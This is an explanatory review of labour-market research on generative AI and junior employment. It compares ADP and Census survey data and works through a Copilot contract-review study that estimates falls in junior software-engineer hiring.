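Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey that covers the years up to 2024. The 2-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey had grown faster in the more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference. The ADP figures are probably a poor guide to the whole economy but a reasonable one to the office jobs where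 people expect hybrid roles.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found that employment of 20–29-year-olds was slightly lower where AI exposure was higher, but after they accounted for remote work and the recession, the difference could have been due to chance. They attribute the gap mainly to the recession. In Sweden, by contrast, Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations.

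Graduate unemployment can stay low even when there are fewer graduate jobs. At the firms in the ADP data, growth in occupations less exposed to AI offset most of the fall in young people's employment in more exposed ones. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop has a job, but she has missed the training an analyst's job would have given her. Similarly, as switchboards disappeared in the 1920s and 1930s, young women who might have become telephone operators found other first jobs.

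### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Some researchers compare employers that use AI with those that don't, instead of relying on exposure to AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Lambert and Schindler report that the study found junior employment fell at these firms mainly because hiring slowed, with departures and promotions contributing little. Senior employment did not fall in the same way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger call this *seniority-biased technological change*, meaning change that lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

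In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of workplace AI use to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that Humlum and Vestergaard estimated little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against a large early shock to people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about graduates looking for their first job. AI may also change work by creating new tasks, which might not affect hours or pay.

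Comparisons between adopters and other firms can mislead because the two groups were different to begin with. Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms that eventually bought GitHub Copilot with firms that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, before Copilot was available to companies. Relative to the other firms, their technical hiring fell by about 10%, which would suggest that AI destroys jobs, but their technical workforce grew by about 7%, which would suggest the opposite.

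### Using contract dates to isolate Copilot's effect

Raymond and Dillon avoided the problem by using the dates of contract reviews. They followed 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe, which together employ about 38% of US programmers. All of them already paid for GitHub's service for storing and managing code, and each had a scheduled review of that contract. A large company needs its lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software, and a contract review already brings these people together. Firms with an early review therefore tended to buy Copilot sooner after it went on sale to companies in January 2023.

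GitHub's records from December 2022 fixed the dates used in the study, so a firm could not have chosen its date because of how Copilot later affected its hiring. The researchers compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Four quarters after a review, firms were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot.
2. Their technical hiring was about 7% lower, or 0.073 lower in logarithms, which economists use so that they can divide percentage changes.
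3. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference came from the roughly one firm in five that adopted because of its review. At those firms, hiring fell by 0.073/0.215 = 0.34 in logarithms. Since e^(−0.34) = 0.71, that is a fall of 29%.

The method's weak point is the assumption in the third step. If companies also reset their hiring budgets at contract reviews, ordinary hiring cuts would look like an effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon checked reviews that took place before Copilot went on sale to companies and found no effect on technical hiring. After Copilot's launch, reviews had no detectable effect on accountant hiring either, which makes a company-wide freeze unlikely.

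The 29% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The researchers found no clear change in departures, as in the ADP data. Firms also had fewer technical vacancies open but took no longer to fill them, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Dillon works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so her employer had little to gain from a finding that Copilot reduces hiring.

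### Junior hiring in code-heavy roles

To find out which jobs shrank, Raymond and Dillon had a Claude model read job descriptions from people's LinkedIn profiles and estimate how much of each job was coding. The share was 47% for software engineers, and also above the median for application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers. It was lower for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers, as low as 5%.

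Hiring fell in junior jobs that consisted mostly of coding. Neither coding content nor seniority alone predicted where it fell. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40%, with a plausible range from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. Hiring of experienced software engineers showed no clear change.

Copilot was still mainly an assistant in these years, which in Ide and Talamàs's model should favor juniors, and it did seem to help them most in Microsoft's trial. Yet employers hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon explain how this can happen with a simple formula for the labor a firm needs from any group of workers:

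labor = share of the work × total work / productivity

Suppose Copilot makes juniors 40% more productive, the firm takes on 10% more software work, and seniors use Copilot to take over some of the juniors' tasks, which cuts the juniors' share of the work from 50% to 40%. The firm then needs 37% less junior labor (0.8 × 1.1/1.4 ≈ 0.63). If seniors didn't take over any of those tasks, it would need 21% less.

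The hiring data can't separate the effects of total work, productivity and who does which tasks. But total work affects juniors and seniors in the same firm alike, so the difference between them must come from one of the other two. This is consistent with the senior–AI complementarity that Rost and Stephany describe, but also with larger productivity gains for juniors.

Companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New hires at this level were about 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. These companies hired fewer junior software engineers, but the researchers found no similar change in the juniors' qualifications. Seniorization would lead companies to look for more qualified juniors.

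### Whether other junior jobs grew

Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that adoption lowers this share to 52%. On its own, the drop could mean that entry-level work is being reshaped, with beginners moving into broader technical jobs, or that coding jobs are being removed, which would raise the share of other roles.

In the same estimates, the logarithm of junior hiring four quarters after a review was 0.105 lower in code-heavy roles and 0.074 higher in other technical roles. Dividing both by 0.215 and converting from logarithms gives a fall of about 39% in code-heavy roles and a rise of about 41% in the others. The table applies these changes to 100 junior hires and compares them with a case in which hiring in other roles did not change.

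| Junior technical hires | Before Copilot | With Copilot, as estimated | If other roles had not grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-heavy roles | 72 | 44 | 44 |
| Other technical roles | 28 | 39 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 72 |
| Share in code-heavy roles | 72% | about 52% | 61% |

By the best estimate, junior hiring in other technical roles rose in number as well as in share. The increase offset about 11 of the 28 hires lost in code-heavy roles, so total junior technical hiring fell by about a sixth. That means the average firm hired roughly seven fewer juniors a quarter in code-heavy roles and three more in other technical roles.

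The increase is much less certain than it looks from the arithmetic. The estimates for junior hiring were positive in all four of the less code-heavy roles, but Raymond and Dillon say they show "no clear changes". They do firmly establish that junior hiring did worse in code-heavy roles than in other technical roles. The evidence that junior jobs were removed is therefore stronger than the evidence that other jobs replaced them, and neither estimate supports the claim that these firms maintained their number of junior technical posts.

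The growing roles aren't necessarily hybrid junior roles. A junior infrastructure engineer might spend her day checking an AI agent's work or replacing faulty equipment. If a junior software engineer moved from writing code to directing AI but kept her title, this study would miss the change.

The "junior" category is also broad. It includes interns and trainees, but the average junior software engineer in the data had finished a bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job. People looking for their first job may have done better or worse than the average for the category.

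The estimates cover only large firms that already used GitHub. Graduates these firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller companies or at firms that adopted Copilot later. But if adopters took business from competitors, those competitors may have hired less too.

### How much of the hiring slowdown AI explains

The Copilot study also gives a rough answer to the dispute over causes, at least for technical jobs. Average technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of that fall in three ways. Copilot explains 10% of the fall if they count only the average effect of reaching a contract review, 19% if they count the effect on firms that adopted because of a review, and 51% if they assume every adopter responded as strongly as those firms.

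None of these calculations gives a strict upper limit, since firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have cut hiring by more, or by less if they used the tool to take on more projects. But even on the third calculation, about half of the slowdown has other causes, which could include higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic overhiring and a change in how the United States taxes software research. Other AI tools could also have contributed, although Copilot had little competition among large companies until mid-2025. The data end in mid-2025, before most of these firms could have used coding agents.
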